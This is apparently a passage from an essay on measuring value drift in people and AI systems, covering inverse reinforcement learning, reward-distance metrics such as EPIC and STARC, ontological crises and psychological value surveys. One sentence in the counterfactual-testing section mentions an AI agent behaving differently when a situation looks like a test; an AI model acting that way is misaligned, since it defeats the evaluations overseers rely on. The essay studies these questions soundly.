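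In *The Value Change Problem* (2023), Nora Ammann objects to this kind of move. She accepts that instrumental values change with beliefs, as when someone who wants a yellow box for the chocolates in it loses interest on learning that it is empty. In another example, Garry sets out to appreciate poetry and succeeds. Ammann objects to saying that he valued pleasure all along and merely discovered a new source of it, because people can always invent a higher value to play this part. A similar objection applies to defending Alfrink with hidden selfish preferences. Knowing that Garry seeks pleasure doesn't help anyone predict whether he will like jazz. Ammann also thinks that such abstract descriptions make it harder to come to value new things. If Garry's friend Harriet tells him what she finds marvellous in a poem, he may want to read it, but he probably won't if she calls poetry an effective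 strategy for seeking pleasure.

Another way to argue that values stay fixed is to say that children already have their adult values in a latent form. Ammann gives the example of a child who finds all violence atrocious. The child might become a pacifist, or might come to believe that only a state with a monopoly on force can keep violence down. If the child's experiences determine which, the adult's values were not fixed in advance. If a latent value determines it, nobody can identify that value until the child has grown up, so assuming it exists doesn't improve anyone's predictions. That leaves little reason to believe in latent values, though it doesn't prove that there are none.

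Ammann's main argument is less convincing. People have limited minds and keep meeting situations they have never imagined, and she thinks they can take a stance on something truly new only by changing their values. But a general value can cover cases that nobody has thought of. A woman who hates cruelty will probably object to cruelty towards a species that biologists discover tomorrow, without changing her values. New situations require new values only when the old ones don't settle what to think, as may be true of artificial wombs.

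Her classification of value changes is still useful. *Replacement* substitutes a new value for an old one, as when Anna gives up meat because she has changed her mind about the moral status of animals. *Development* adds a value, as when Bob comes to value compassion while still valuing courage. *Refinement* makes an existing value more detailed, as when Clara, who used to think that honesty meant not knowingly saying false things, comes to think it also rules out deceiving people with true ones. But the donor's test is relevant to Anna. If she stopped eating meat when she learned that pigs feel pain, and would happily eat an animal that felt none, her values may not have changed.

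Ammann also suggests that a genuine change in values makes a substantial difference to how someone reasons and behaves, and that it could have gone another way. A man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint hasn't come to value generosity. Ammann adds the second requirement to exclude the mere unfolding of something already there, but this seems too strict. Even if puberty made it inevitable that a child would start to care about romance, a fifteen-year-old who writes love poems would value something she didn't value at nine. Ammann admits that saying a change could have gone differently "in the relevant sense" passes over a lot of detail.

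### When different things stand out

The Bay Area resident doesn't fit any of this neatly, since they know as much about poverty as they ever did and haven't adopted a new ideal. *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (Dietrich and List, 2011) discusses a similar person, who starts out poor, gradually becomes richer and catches "affluenza". This person hasn't forgotten any facts, but no longer cares about the aspects of things related to poverty and pays great attention to luxury. Dietrich and List explain that different properties have become *motivationally salient*, meaning that they now shape the person's preferences.

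*Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2010) gives the simplest illustration. An agent ranks the combinations of two properties a cake can have: sweet and healthy comes first, then healthy alone, then sweet alone, then neither. Dietrich and List call this ranking the agent's *weighing relation*. However, she compares cakes only by the properties that are salient to her at the time. When both are salient, she prefers a healthy cake that isn't sweet to a sweet one that isn't healthy. When only sweetness is salient, she prefers the sweet one. When neither is salient, she doesn't mind which cake she gets.

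Let *M* be the set of salient properties, and let *M*(*x*) be the properties in *M* that cake *x* has. The agent likes *x* at least as much as *y* exactly when *M*(*x*) ranks at least as high as *M*(*y*) in her weighing relation. A change in *M* can therefore reverse her preference between two cakes while her weighing relation stays the same.

Suppose the donor ranks saving a child's life above helping people she knows. While both are salient to her, she gives abroad. After several years on the board of her children's school, perhaps only helping people she knows is salient, and she gives to the school. Dietrich and List would say that her preferences have changed but her weighing relation hasn't. They also offer another description, on which her preferences among the options as she perceives them are stable, and only her perception of the options has changed. They suggest that psychologists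 may have to decide which description is better.

How easily the old property becomes salient again matters more to the question of drift. If the donor goes back to giving abroad as soon as a friend mentions malaria, she had only been distracted. If friends mention it every month and she no longer treats it as a reason to give, it is hard to see how she differs from someone who has stopped caring. On Scheffler's account, valuing something includes a tendency to treat it as a reason, and she would have lost that tendency.

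Dietrich and List think that defenders of fixed values can't, in general, redescribe shifts in salience as the arrival of new information. A man fighting an alcohol addiction stays out of a bar because he expects the wine inside to tempt him. He doesn't expect to learn anything there. If he expected only to learn something, he would have no reason to stay away, since more information doesn't lead an ideally rational person with fixed preferences to make worse decisions. People also switch back and forth between preferences as their surroundings change, whereas they normally retain information once they have learned it. Describing the options so finely that every switch counted as learning something would require the man to have beliefs and preferences about a vast number of possibilities that he has surely never considered.

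Salience could become as empty an explanation as Garry's pursuit of pleasure. After any choice, a theorist could say that whichever property would explain it must have been salient. Dietrich and List answer that the model makes testable predictions once someone adds a hypothesis about which properties can be salient, which situations make them salient, or how the agent ranks them. For example, if at most three yes-or-no properties can be salient at a time, the agent can sort her options into at most eight levels, because three such properties have only 2³ = 8 combinations. For the Bay Area resident, the hypothesis could be that daily exposure makes poverty less salient. Going for a walk with a friend who is shocked to see the tents for the first time should then bring back some of the frustration.

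### What behaviour cannot separate

All these comparisons assume that people act fairly sensibly on what they believe and want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that much depends on this assumption. The paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer program tries to infer what a person wants from what the person does.

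Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by two components. A *reward function* R assigns each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants to take it. A *planner* p turns a reward function into a *policy* π, which is a rule for what to do in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The person's behaviour is then p(R) = π, and the program is given only π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever reward function it is given.

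At least four interpretations therefore fit everything the donor does:

- She wants children to recover from malaria, and is fairly good at choosing gifts that help them.
- She wants children to die of malaria, and is so consistently bad at bringing this about that she saves them.
- She wants nothing, and would make the same gifts whatever she wanted.
- She wants only to do exactly what she does at each moment, and succeeds perfectly.

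Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. The interpretations on which the donor wants nothing, or wants only to do what she does, are among the simplest by this measure, because a program that already contains her policy needs only a few more lines to state them. The murderous interpretation is about as simple as the sensible one, since reversing both her wants and her planning takes little more than two minus signs.

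Armstrong and Mindermann prove these claims for any reasonable programming language, though what makes a language reasonable is an open problem. They also argue, less formally, that the sensible interpretation is more complicated than the simplest ones because it has to specify when the donor is biased and by how much. The result limits the use of Dennett's idea that a real pattern is one that shortens a description. Counting rules can show that the donor's pattern of giving has changed, but not what she wanted before or afterwards.

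It adds another possible explanation for how her behaviour changed over the ten years. Her planner may have changed while her reward function stayed the same. She may still want the same things for distant children, but be more tired and forgetful, and less able to resist buying things from a kitchen catalogue.

Even the friend's study doesn't solve the problem. A full policy includes what the donor would do after reading any study, so a stubborn interpreter can reconcile her response with any values. If she goes back to giving abroad, he can say that she wants the children to die and has misjudged how to achieve it.

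Nobody would take him seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is because people share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they can't have derived from observation alone. Their result shows that the donor's choices reveal what she wants only to someone who already assumes some things about her. It doesn't show that there is no truth about what she wants.

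Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch later showed in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that if an agent pursues reward with a known degree of randomness, its choices in two sufficiently different environments can determine its reward function, apart from an added constant. This is a strong assumption about how the agent chooses. People's mistakes are often systematic, and a program that treats a systematic mistake as random noise will infer that the person wanted the result.

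In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues tried instead to have a program learn the biases, using simulated agents. Learning a bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but it required an approximate planner, which lost more accuracy than the learning gained. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2023), Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan found that even a small error about how someone chooses can, in the worst case, lead to a very large error about what they want. Under some further conditions, the second error stays in proportion to the first.

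One can also look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and has a hand so strong that she loses only if he holds the two remaining tens. She calls. She may want his money and have calculated that he probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and have concluded from his confident play that he does have them. Both explanations fit the call, though the aims are opposite. If Alice were a computer program, we might be able to tell from her code whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, as long as the names in the code meant what they seemed to mean. If she were human, we would watch what she did when she knew Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice, but they say it would work only because we already make many normative assumptions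 about other people.

### Restoring the old conditions

Anyone who grants those assumptions can use a counterfactual test, which is to ask how the donor at thirty-five would respond if she had the factual beliefs and circumstances she had at twenty-five and acted on them about as competently as she did then. Her values have changed if and only if she would respond differently than she did at twenty-five. The donor who read that the nets go unused hasn't changed her values, because she would give again if she trusted the charity. Neither has the one who took a pay cut, since she would give more if she had her old salary. The one who has come to care more about her kitchen would still give less, so her values have changed.

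For AI systems, engineers can often carry out the test instead of imagining it. If the investment agent has begun to favour profitable firms over those that cut emissions, engineers can run a copy with the same weights and memory and give it verified emissions figures. If the copy goes back to favouring firms that cut emissions, the original agent was probably acting on bad data. Engineers can repeat this hundreds of times, changing one fact at a time, which nobody can do with the donor. The results may mislead them if the agent behaves differently when the situation looks like a test.

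The test requires a boundary between factual beliefs and values, and some beliefs don't fall clearly on either side. Suppose the donor has come to believe that her family comes first. If the test reverses this belief too, her values will appear unchanged, but only because the test has undone the change in question. It should therefore restore only her earlier beliefs about matters such as bed nets and leave her moral conclusions alone. But she may also have come to think that foreign charity is condescending, which is partly a factual claim about how charities treat people and partly a judgement of that treatment.

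It is similarly hard to decide how much of her old circumstances to restore. Giving her back her old salary seems fair. Taking away her children, and her memories of them, would come close to replacing her with her younger self, who would respond as she always did. Barak's depression could count as a circumstance or as part of what he is now like, and he passes the test only if it counts as a circumstance.

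Restoring the old conditions in practice can also create the value being tested for. If the donor spent a year among friends who give, and by the end was giving a tenth of her salary, her concern might have been there all along, or she might have formed a new one the same way she formed the first.

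## Comparing what is valued at two times

A counterfactual test can show that the donor's values have changed, but not by how much. Measuring the amount seems easiest for a machine like Omohundro's, which stores its utility function in a file that an engineer can copy. Suppose one manages the donor's spare money. In January the file assigns 0 to spending a sum on her, 0.4 to giving it locally and 1 to giving it abroad. In June it assigns these options 2, 3.2 and 5.

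All three numbers have gone up, but the machine's preferences have not changed. Each June number is three times the January number plus two, so only the scale is different, as when a temperature is converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit. A gamble that leads to a gift abroad with probability *p*, and otherwise to spending on the donor, has an expected utility of *p* by the January file, so the machine prefers it to a certain local gift whenever *p* is above 0.4. By the June file, the gamble's expected utility is 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the local gift's 3.2 whenever *p* is above 0.4.

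Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, give the general rule that two utility functions represent the same preferences among all such gambles if and only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So even when utility functions are stored as files, an engineer who compares two of them number by number may wrongly conclude that the values have changed.

### How far the donor moved

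The donor has no file that lists her utilities, but suppose we grant the assumptions needed to infer them from what she does, and we find that they were (0, 0.4, 1) at twenty-five. By thirty-five they might be (0, 0.7, 1) or (0, 1, 0.7).

One way to measure the change is to count the pairs of options whose order she has reversed. Another is to rescale each set of utilities to run from 0 to 1 and find the largest difference for any option.

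| Later utilities, compared with (0, 0.4, 1) | Largest difference before rescaling | Pairs reversed | Largest difference after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3.2, 5) | 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| (0, 0.7, 1) | 0.3 | 0 of 3 | 0.3 |
| (0, 1, 0.7) | 0.6 | 1 of 3 | 0.6 |

The donor still ranks her options in the same order at (0, 0.7, 1), but the chance of success at which she would switch to a risky gift abroad has risen from 0.4 to 0.7. She would now refuse an even gamble that she would once have accepted. A researcher who asks her only to rank her options will miss this change. The ranking is enough only if she never has to choose under uncertainty, and donors nearly always have to.

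Which of two changes is larger can also depend on the measure. Someone who goes from (0, 0.98, 1) to (0, 1, 0.98) has reversed a pair, though she hardly minded which of the two she got. Someone who goes from (0, 0.05, 1) to (0, 0.95, 1) has reversed no pair, but she now values a local gift that she used to think nearly worthless almost as much as her favourite.

When the donor's utilities become (0, 0.7, 1), we can say that the local gift has risen from 0.4 while the other two options have stayed the same. But (0, 0.4, 0.57) represents the same preferences, so we can equally say that the local gift has stayed at 0.4 while the gift abroad has fallen from 1. Neither description is more correct, just as the pound falling against the dollar is the same event as the dollar rising against the pound. It also follows that if she came to care exactly half as much about everything, her utilities would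 represent the same preferences as before. In this framework, saying that her altruism has weakened can only mean that it has weakened relative to something else.

Following Skalse and colleagues' geometric picture of utility functions, we can set the utility of spending on herself to zero and draw the other two utilities as an arrow on a sheet of paper, with the local gift measured along the bottom and the gift abroad up the side. Multiplying both utilities by the same positive number changes only the arrow's length, so her preferences depend only on its direction. At twenty-five, it points about 68 degrees above the horizontal. If her utilities become (0, 0.7, 1), it turns 13 degrees, and if they become (0, 1, 0.7), it turns 33. These angles depend on what we set to zero. If we set the average of the three utilities to zero instead, the turns are about 20 and 54 degrees. But it still makes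 sense to say that the arrow has turned, just as a ship's heading can change from north to north-east although the heading is not an object on the ship.

### Satisfaction in instalments

A single choice among three options leaves out the order in which things happen. In reinforcement learning, the method of training AI systems by reward, a *reward function* assigns a number to each step, made up of a state, an action and the state that follows. A policy is better the higher its expected total reward, with reward that comes *t* steps later multiplied by γ^*t*, where γ is usually a little below 1. Two reward functions can assign different numbers to every step and still make the same policy best.

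In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified potential shaping as the main way a reward can change without changing which policies are best. Potential shaping assigns each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for every step from *s* to *s*′, where γ is the discount factor. Over a long run, the potential added on entering a state cancels out on leaving it. The remaining change in total reward depends only on the starting point, which the agent's choices can't affect, so the best policies stay the same.

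Suppose that at twenty-five the donor gets no satisfaction from choosing a charity and 1 from sending the money. At thirty-five she gets 0.5 from choosing, 0.5 from sending, and −0.5 from disappointment if she chooses a charity but then drops the idea. Ignoring discounting, a completed gift brings her 1 at both ages, and an abandoned one brings 0. Her feelings have changed at every step but give her no reason to act differently. This change is potential shaping, with a potential of 0.5 once she has chosen a charity and 0 otherwise. Without the disappointment, the change would not be potential shaping, and she could collect 0.5 again and again by choosing charities and never sending the money. Ng, Harada and Russell showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change other than shaping and positive rescaling may alter which policy is best.

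Worley describes valuing as the brain sensing that an act is good. This creates a problem when sending money feels half as good to a donor as it once did, but she still makes every choice she would have made before. His account suggests that her values have drifted.

### Distances between reward functions

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, devised a distance that ignores such differences. They call it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, and it has two stages. The first puts each reward function *R* into a standard form that removes any shaping:

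C(*R*)(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + E[γ*R*(*s*′, *A*, *S*′) − *R*(*s*, *A*, *S*′) − γ*R*(*S*, *A*, *S*′)]

E is the average over randomly drawn states *S* and *S*′ and actions *A*. The formula takes the reward for a step, adds the discounted average reward for steps out of the state it leads to, and subtracts the average reward for steps out of the state it began in. The last term removes any constant. If shaping has raised the potential of a state, the reward for entering it is higher and the rewards for leaving it are lower by a matching amount, so the effects cancel.

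The second stage calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms and converts it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Unrelated rewards have a correlation of zero, which gives a distance of about 0.71, so a distance of 0.7 does not mean that two rewards are "70% different".

For rewards that depend only on the state, *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses a version that needs only the correlation. With the donor's three options weighted equally, the distance from her original utilities is 0.17 for (0, 0.7, 1) and 0.45 for (0, 1, 0.7).

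The same change can count as none, moderate or total, depending on the weights. Suppose her utilities are now (0, 1, 0.7). If a researcher compares only spending on herself with giving locally, the distance is 0, because her ranking of those two has not changed. If the researcher compares only giving locally with giving abroad, the distance is 1, the maximum.

Gleave and colleagues recommend comparing values across a wide range of situations that could plausibly arise, including some that haven't arisen yet. Their example is an agent that should prefer A to B and B to C, but has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. It behaves perfectly while A is available, but goes to C, the worst place, if A disappears. Similarly, the donor might go on giving abroad for years after she has stopped preferring local charity to her kitchen, and nobody would notice until the foreign charity closed.

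They also proved that if the EPIC distance between two reward functions is small, an agent that follows the best policy for one can lose only a limited amount by the standard of the other. The limit depends on the size of the rewards, the discount and how well the comparison covers the situations that the policies lead to. For the donor, a small distance would limit how bad her decisions at thirty-five could be by her standards at twenty-five.

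Skalse and colleagues, including Gleave, found two faults in EPIC. It can assign a positive distance to reward functions that rank every policy in the same order, so it can indicate drift where there is none. Its limit on losses also depends on the size of the rewards, when it should depend on the gap between the best policy and the worst. If that gap is small, a policy chosen using one reward function can lose nearly all of it under the other, even when the EPIC distance is low.

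Their alternative is a family of measures called STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison. A STARC measure puts each reward function into a standard form, divides it by its size, and takes the distance between the results. One way to get the standard form is to pick a fixed policy, such as acting at random, and calculate the expected future reward from each state under it. The standard form of a step is its expected reward, plus the discounted future reward from the state it leads to, minus the future reward from the state it started from. A STARC distance is 0 exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies alike, and it gives both a lower and an upper bound on the worst possible loss. All STARC measures therefore give the same result on whether anything has changed, though they may differ on which of two changes was larger.

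They achieve this partly by ignoring how an action's reward is divided among its possible results, as long as the average stays the same. Suppose a gift abroad works with probability 0.8. At twenty-five, the donor gets a reward of 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. At thirty-five, she gets 0.8 for having sent it, whatever happens to the children. The average is 0.8 at both ages, so the STARC distance is 0. Yet she has stopped caring about the children and started caring about having given, which is the sort of change people worry about. If the charity's success rate fell to 0.2, at twenty-five she would switch to the local gift, worth 0.4 to her, while at thirty-five she would keep giving abroad.

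STARC distances are specific to an environment, so recalculating the distance at the lower success rate would reveal the difference. EPIC is designed not to depend on how the environment behaves, and would generally show a difference between the two women from the start. That seems the better answer to a question about values, though STARC is probably more useful for predicting what the donor will do next year. In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with the actual losses, compared with 0.856 for the most closely comparable STARC measure.

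*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes two other distances. One is 0 whenever the best policies are the same, and the other leaves out rewards for situations no policy can reach. The second would not change if the donor changed her mind about how to spend the budget of a country she will never govern.

### What the distances show in practice

Estimates of these distances can be much too high. Skalse and colleagues estimated STARC distances for a simulated robot arm by sampling. The true distance between the original reward function and a shaped version of it is 0, but the estimate was about 0.9. The estimate for the exact opposite of the original was 1.7. The estimates ranked the alternatives correctly, but someone who relied on the 0.9 alone would have reported a large drift in a system whose preferences had not changed. A researcher tracking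 drift therefore needs to know what distance the method gives for two reward functions known to be equivalent.

Missing data cause a similar problem. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) consider an agent on a ten-by-ten grid. If it can jump from any square to any other, there are at least 10,000 possible steps, but if it can move only to neighbouring squares, it will experience fewer than 400. EPIC's standard form relies on averages that include unsampled steps, which can distort its results. Nyanhongo et al. propose a version that copes better with sparse data. They object that the STARC measures that did best in tests require estimates of future reward, which can take nearly as much computation as training a new policy.

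*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) comes close to measuring drift as it happens. It studies methods in which a language model writes a reward function for a simulated robot, then revises it based on how a policy trained on it behaves. The study measured the EPIC distance between each round's best reward function and the one supplied with the task, which the language model was never given. On ten manipulation tasks, the average distance for each of four methods began at roughly 0.2 or 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards, and rose slightly over five rounds, by at most 0.06. The distance rose significantly in ten of the forty combinations of method and task and fell significantly in one.

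These distances had almost no correlation with the robots' scores (−0.08 on the manipulation tasks and +0.08 on a set of movement tasks), so moving away from the original reward was not the same as getting worse at the job. The study also compared each round with a fixed reference, not with the previous round, so a reward function could change a great deal between rounds and stay equally far from the reference.

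### When the concepts change

All these measures need the same options or states at both times. But sometimes the concepts a person's values depended on have changed. The Alignment Forum's *ontological crisis* page gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God. If he used to value doing what God commands, no option he now recognises fits that description, so a researcher has nothing to compare.

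de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a way for an AI system to carry its utility function into a new model of the world. The example is an agent that understands classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model, that model may contain no atoms at all.

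De Blanc proposes keeping the old utility function and finding a map from states in the new model to states in the old one. The agent then gives a new state the utility of the corresponding old state, or of a mixture of old states. The map should let each model simulate the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts an action's effect there, and translates the result back, it should get nearly what the new model predicts directly. The two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match after translation.

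de Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs of the program matched each end with the same end, the second square with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It divided the new middle square almost equally between the two old middle squares. The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

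If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the answer would be less obvious. The map gives the new second square a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5, so the agent now recognises a half-success that didn't exist before. In the old corridor, the second square was one step from the left end, two steps from the right end, and a third of the way along, so the goal could equally have been defined in any of these ways. In the new corridor, the first description picks out the second square, the next picks out the middle square, and the last falls between them. The old utility function doesn't determine which description was meant.

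The program also found different maps from different starting points, and de Blanc called the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. Better computing might fix those problems, but the agent would still need a way to choose which description of its goal to keep.

People can have the same trouble. Suppose that at twenty-five the donor values saving a child, and pictures a particular child who would have died without her net. She then learns that her nets slightly lower the risk for thousands of children, and that nobody will ever know which of them would have died. If she valued reducing deaths, she should keep donating, but if she valued rescuing a particular child, she may have much less reason to. We could describe either continuing or stopping as faithful to her old values.

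Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* compares such cases to a change of scientific theory, where the new theory must still account for familiar observations. Astronomers who learned that the Earth goes round the Sun still had to explain why the Sun appears to rise. By analogy, if the donor's new understanding of risk seems to show that nothing she cared about exists, she should first suspect the translation. This is a sensible default, but it doesn't help her choose between two translations that both preserve most of what she cared about.

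Some concepts are guaranteed to translate from one agent's model to another's. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from a worry they associate with the philosopher Quine, that two models can make identical predictions while using entirely different concepts. They imagine two agents who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, each using some hidden quantity to explain everything the parts have in common. They prove that the first agent's quantity can be worked out from the second's, whatever the second's is, if and only if the first's can also be worked out from either part alone. Temperature in a gas at equilibrium qualifies, because every large region of the gas has the same temperature, and once we know it, the details of one region give no further information about another.

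So de Blanc's thermostat-like agent may have one of the easier goals to translate. The donor's goals are harder, and nobody has shown that "a child's life saved" or "a good life" meets the condition even approximately. The theorem also requires the two models to make the same predictions about the parts being compared, but people often change their concepts because they have learned to expect something different.

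### Whether the utility function is a new essence

The mathematics doesn't support replacing the idea of a generous core with a utility function and supposing that the numbers (0, 0.4, 1) were inside the donor all along and caused her to give. *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes a family of theorems, of which Leonard Savage's is the best known, showing that anyone whose choices satisfy certain rules of consistency behaves *as if* maximising expected utility. The theorems don't establish what produced those choices. The paper also points out that we may be able to assign a utility function even to an agent that acts purely at random.

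A utility function therefore usually describes behaviour without causing it, as a town's average July temperature describes its weather. Omohundro's machine is the exception, because its stored function causes its behaviour. Even then, the numbers the function assigns to outcomes could all change while the machine's preferences stayed the same.

If a utility function is a description of someone's preferences, it can also fail to fit them. The donor may have no preference between some options, such as a local gift and a gamble abroad, without being indifferent. If she were indifferent, adding a pound to either would make her prefer it. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok, 2004) showed that a set of utility functions can represent such incomplete preferences. The person prefers one option to another only if every function in the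 set gives it a higher expected utility.

Suppose that for the donor at twenty-five, spending on herself is worth 0, giving abroad is worth 1, and the local gift is worth anything from 0.3 to 0.8. She prefers the gamble abroad if its chance of success is above 0.8, prefers the local gift if the chance is below 0.3, and has no preference in between. She might therefore take a gamble with a 50% chance in March and refuse it in April without any change in her values.

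If the range later narrows to between 0.5 and 0.6, she has formed preferences where she had none, without reversing any. If it moves to between 0.85 and 0.95, she has reversed some, since she would now refuse a gamble with a chance of 0.82 that she would once definitely have taken. A single number for the distance between her preferences at the two ages would not show this difference.

Preferences may also depend on context. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that organisms judge good and bad with many mechanisms that evolved at different times and respond to different situations, and that therefore no single utility function could calculate the overall value of an outcome. This goes a little too far, because we can always include the situation in the description of the outcome. But Dietrich and List's objection to very fine descriptions would then apply.

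A more modest approach is to compare what a person values in the same setting at two times. Suppose a local gift is worth 0.4 to a donor when she is with her old friends and 0.9 when she is at home. At twenty-five she makes half her decisions in each setting, so the average is 0.65. At thirty-five she makes nine in ten of them at home, so the average is 0.85. A researcher who looked only at the averages would conclude that she had drifted, even though the gift's value to her has not changed in either setting. Comparing each setting separately describes her values more accurately, but the 0.4 will no longer affect her giving if she never sees those friends again.

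## What studies of people and AI systems have measured

Psychologists who study value change ask people what matters to them, then ask again months or years later. They seldom try to infer anyone's utility function. *The Dual Route to Value Change* (Bardi and Goodwin, 2011) defines value change as a change in how someone rates or ranks a value on a questionnaire, on the grounds that people know their own values. By this definition, the donor's values haven't changed if she describes them at thirty-five as she did at twenty-five, however much her giving has changed.

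### Ten values in a circle

Much of this research uses Shalom Schwartz's 1992 scheme of ten basic values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Universalism is concern for all people and for nature, while benevolence is concern for the people one knows. Schwartz arranged the ten in a circle. Neighbouring values often lead to the same behaviour, and values on opposite sides often conflict. For example, an employee who objects to his boss's request can obey, which serves conformity and security, or refuse, which serves self-direction.

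In this scheme, everyone always has the same ten values, and only their relative importance can change. Researchers therefore usually subtract a person's average rating from each of her ratings, so that the scores, like utilities, measure only how much she cares about one thing compared with another. Suppose the donor rates all ten values at 4. If she later rates them all at 5, her scores stay at 0. If she raises only hedonism to 5, her average becomes 4.1, and the other nine scores fall to −0.1 even though she answered those questions as before.

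The ten values are also very broad. If the donor moves her money from bed nets to hens, she may still be acting on universalism, and her questionnaire scores may not change. If she moves it from strangers to her own children, she goes from universalism to benevolence, but these are neighbours in the circle, so the scheme predicts that they will rise and fall together.

In *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* (2009), Bardi, Lee and colleagues surveyed four groups twice to test whether values move together in this way when people change.

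| People | Interval | Changes in average importance |
|---|---|---|
| 811 school students in Germany and neighbouring countries, average age 15 | 9 months | Power, achievement and self-direction rose; benevolence and universalism fell |
| 129 students at a British university, average age 20 | 1 year | Power rose; benevolence fell |
| 119 students at the same university, average age 20 | 3 months | Power and universalism rose |
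| 135 Australian adults, average age 39 | 2 years | Hedonism rose |

Bardi and colleagues calculated how much each value had risen or fallen for each person, then checked which changes tended to occur together. In all four groups, the pattern of changes looked much like Schwartz's circle. When one value became more important to someone, its neighbours tended to rise slightly and its opposites to fall. Bardi and colleagues think repeated conflict explains this. Someone who came to care more about both conformity and self-direction would feel torn whenever his boss asked for something objectionable, and in time one of the two values would probably weaken.

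The fit to the circle was far from perfect. Universalism and benevolence swapped places in three of the four groups, and the circle's two dimensions accounted for only about a third of the variation in people's changes. The scoring also helps produce the pattern, because scores in three groups were relative, so if power rose, another value had to fall. Bardi and colleagues reply that this doesn't determine *which* value falls, and that seems right. The study is decent evidence that values change in an organised way, though it relies entirely on self-reports.

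### How stable people's values are

Psychologists usually measure stability by the correlation between people's scores at two times. These correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.76 in the three student groups and from 0.26 to 0.58 among the Australian adults. Earlier research reviewed by Bardi and colleagues found correlations of about 0.9 over a month and 0.6 over two years in people without particular life changes. Vecchione and colleagues (2026) later followed adolescents for four years. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, summarise this research as showing that values persist through adulthood and even adolescence, with moderate shifts in particular priorities.

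These correlations show only whether people keep their places relative to one another. If every student came to value power more by the same amount, the correlation would be a perfect 1, although everyone had changed. The school students' average values did shift while their correlations stayed around 0.6. An unreliable questionnaire also lowers the correlation, even when nobody has changed. If half the variation in scores is measurement error, the correlation will be only about 0.5 for people whose values stay exactly the same. The questionnaire scores for some of the ten values are nearly that unreliable.

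Among the Australians, people who had been through more upheaval, such as a bereavement, changed their values more. The correlation was 0.25, so upheaval accounted for about 6% of the differences in how much people changed. Age mattered less. Upheaval predicted how much people changed but mostly didn't predict which values changed, perhaps because a bereavement makes some people more devout and others less.

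Two surveys also can't show whether a change lasts. Another team found that security became more important to Finnish students after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and later returned to its earlier level. A researcher who had stopped after the second survey would have reported a change of values. That would be correct by Bardi and Goodwin's definition, which includes temporary changes, but most people who speak of drift seem to mean something longer-lasting.

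### One answer, three kinds of change

Suppose a questionnaire asks the donor to rate from 1 to 7 how important it is to her to help people in need. In *Measuring Change and Persistence in Human Affairs* (1976), Robert Golembiewski, Keith Billingsley and Samuel Yeager distinguished three kinds of change that can occur between two answers to such a question. They studied programmes meant to improve organisations, but their distinction applies just as well to values.

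In **alpha change**, the level changes while the scale and the concept stay the same. The donor answers 6 at twenty-five and 4 at thirty-five because she cares less.

In **beta change**, the person recalibrates the scale. At thirty, the donor befriends a nurse who spends every holiday volunteering in a refugee camp. She now thinks a 6 describes someone like the nurse, so she rates herself a 4, though she cares as much as she ever did. Beta change can also hide a real decline. If her new neighbours give nothing, she may still rate herself a 6 when she gives only 2%.

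In **gamma change**, the concept itself changes. The donor associates "people in need" with strangers in distant countries at twenty-five, and with a lonely neighbour and her own ageing parents at thirty-five. She answers 6 both times, although the question means something different to her the second time.

Researchers can look for beta change by asking the donor, at thirty-five, to rate her younger self by her present standards. If she now gives her younger self a 4, her scale has probably moved, unless she misremembers what she was like. To find gamma change, Golembiewski and colleagues checked whether people's answers to many questions still grouped in the same way. This works better for a group than for one person, because one person's idea of need can change without altering the pattern across the whole sample.

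Beta change is a fault in the measuring scale, but gamma change may be exactly what someone worried about drift wants to know about, rather than an error that hides the real change. The donor who gradually stopped counting strangers as "people in need" has changed at least as much as one whose rating fell from 6 to 4.

Researchers have an advantage when they study AI systems, because they can have the same unchanged model score answers from both January and June. This keeps the scoring standard constant, even if it is a poor one.

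### Values that were missing from the start

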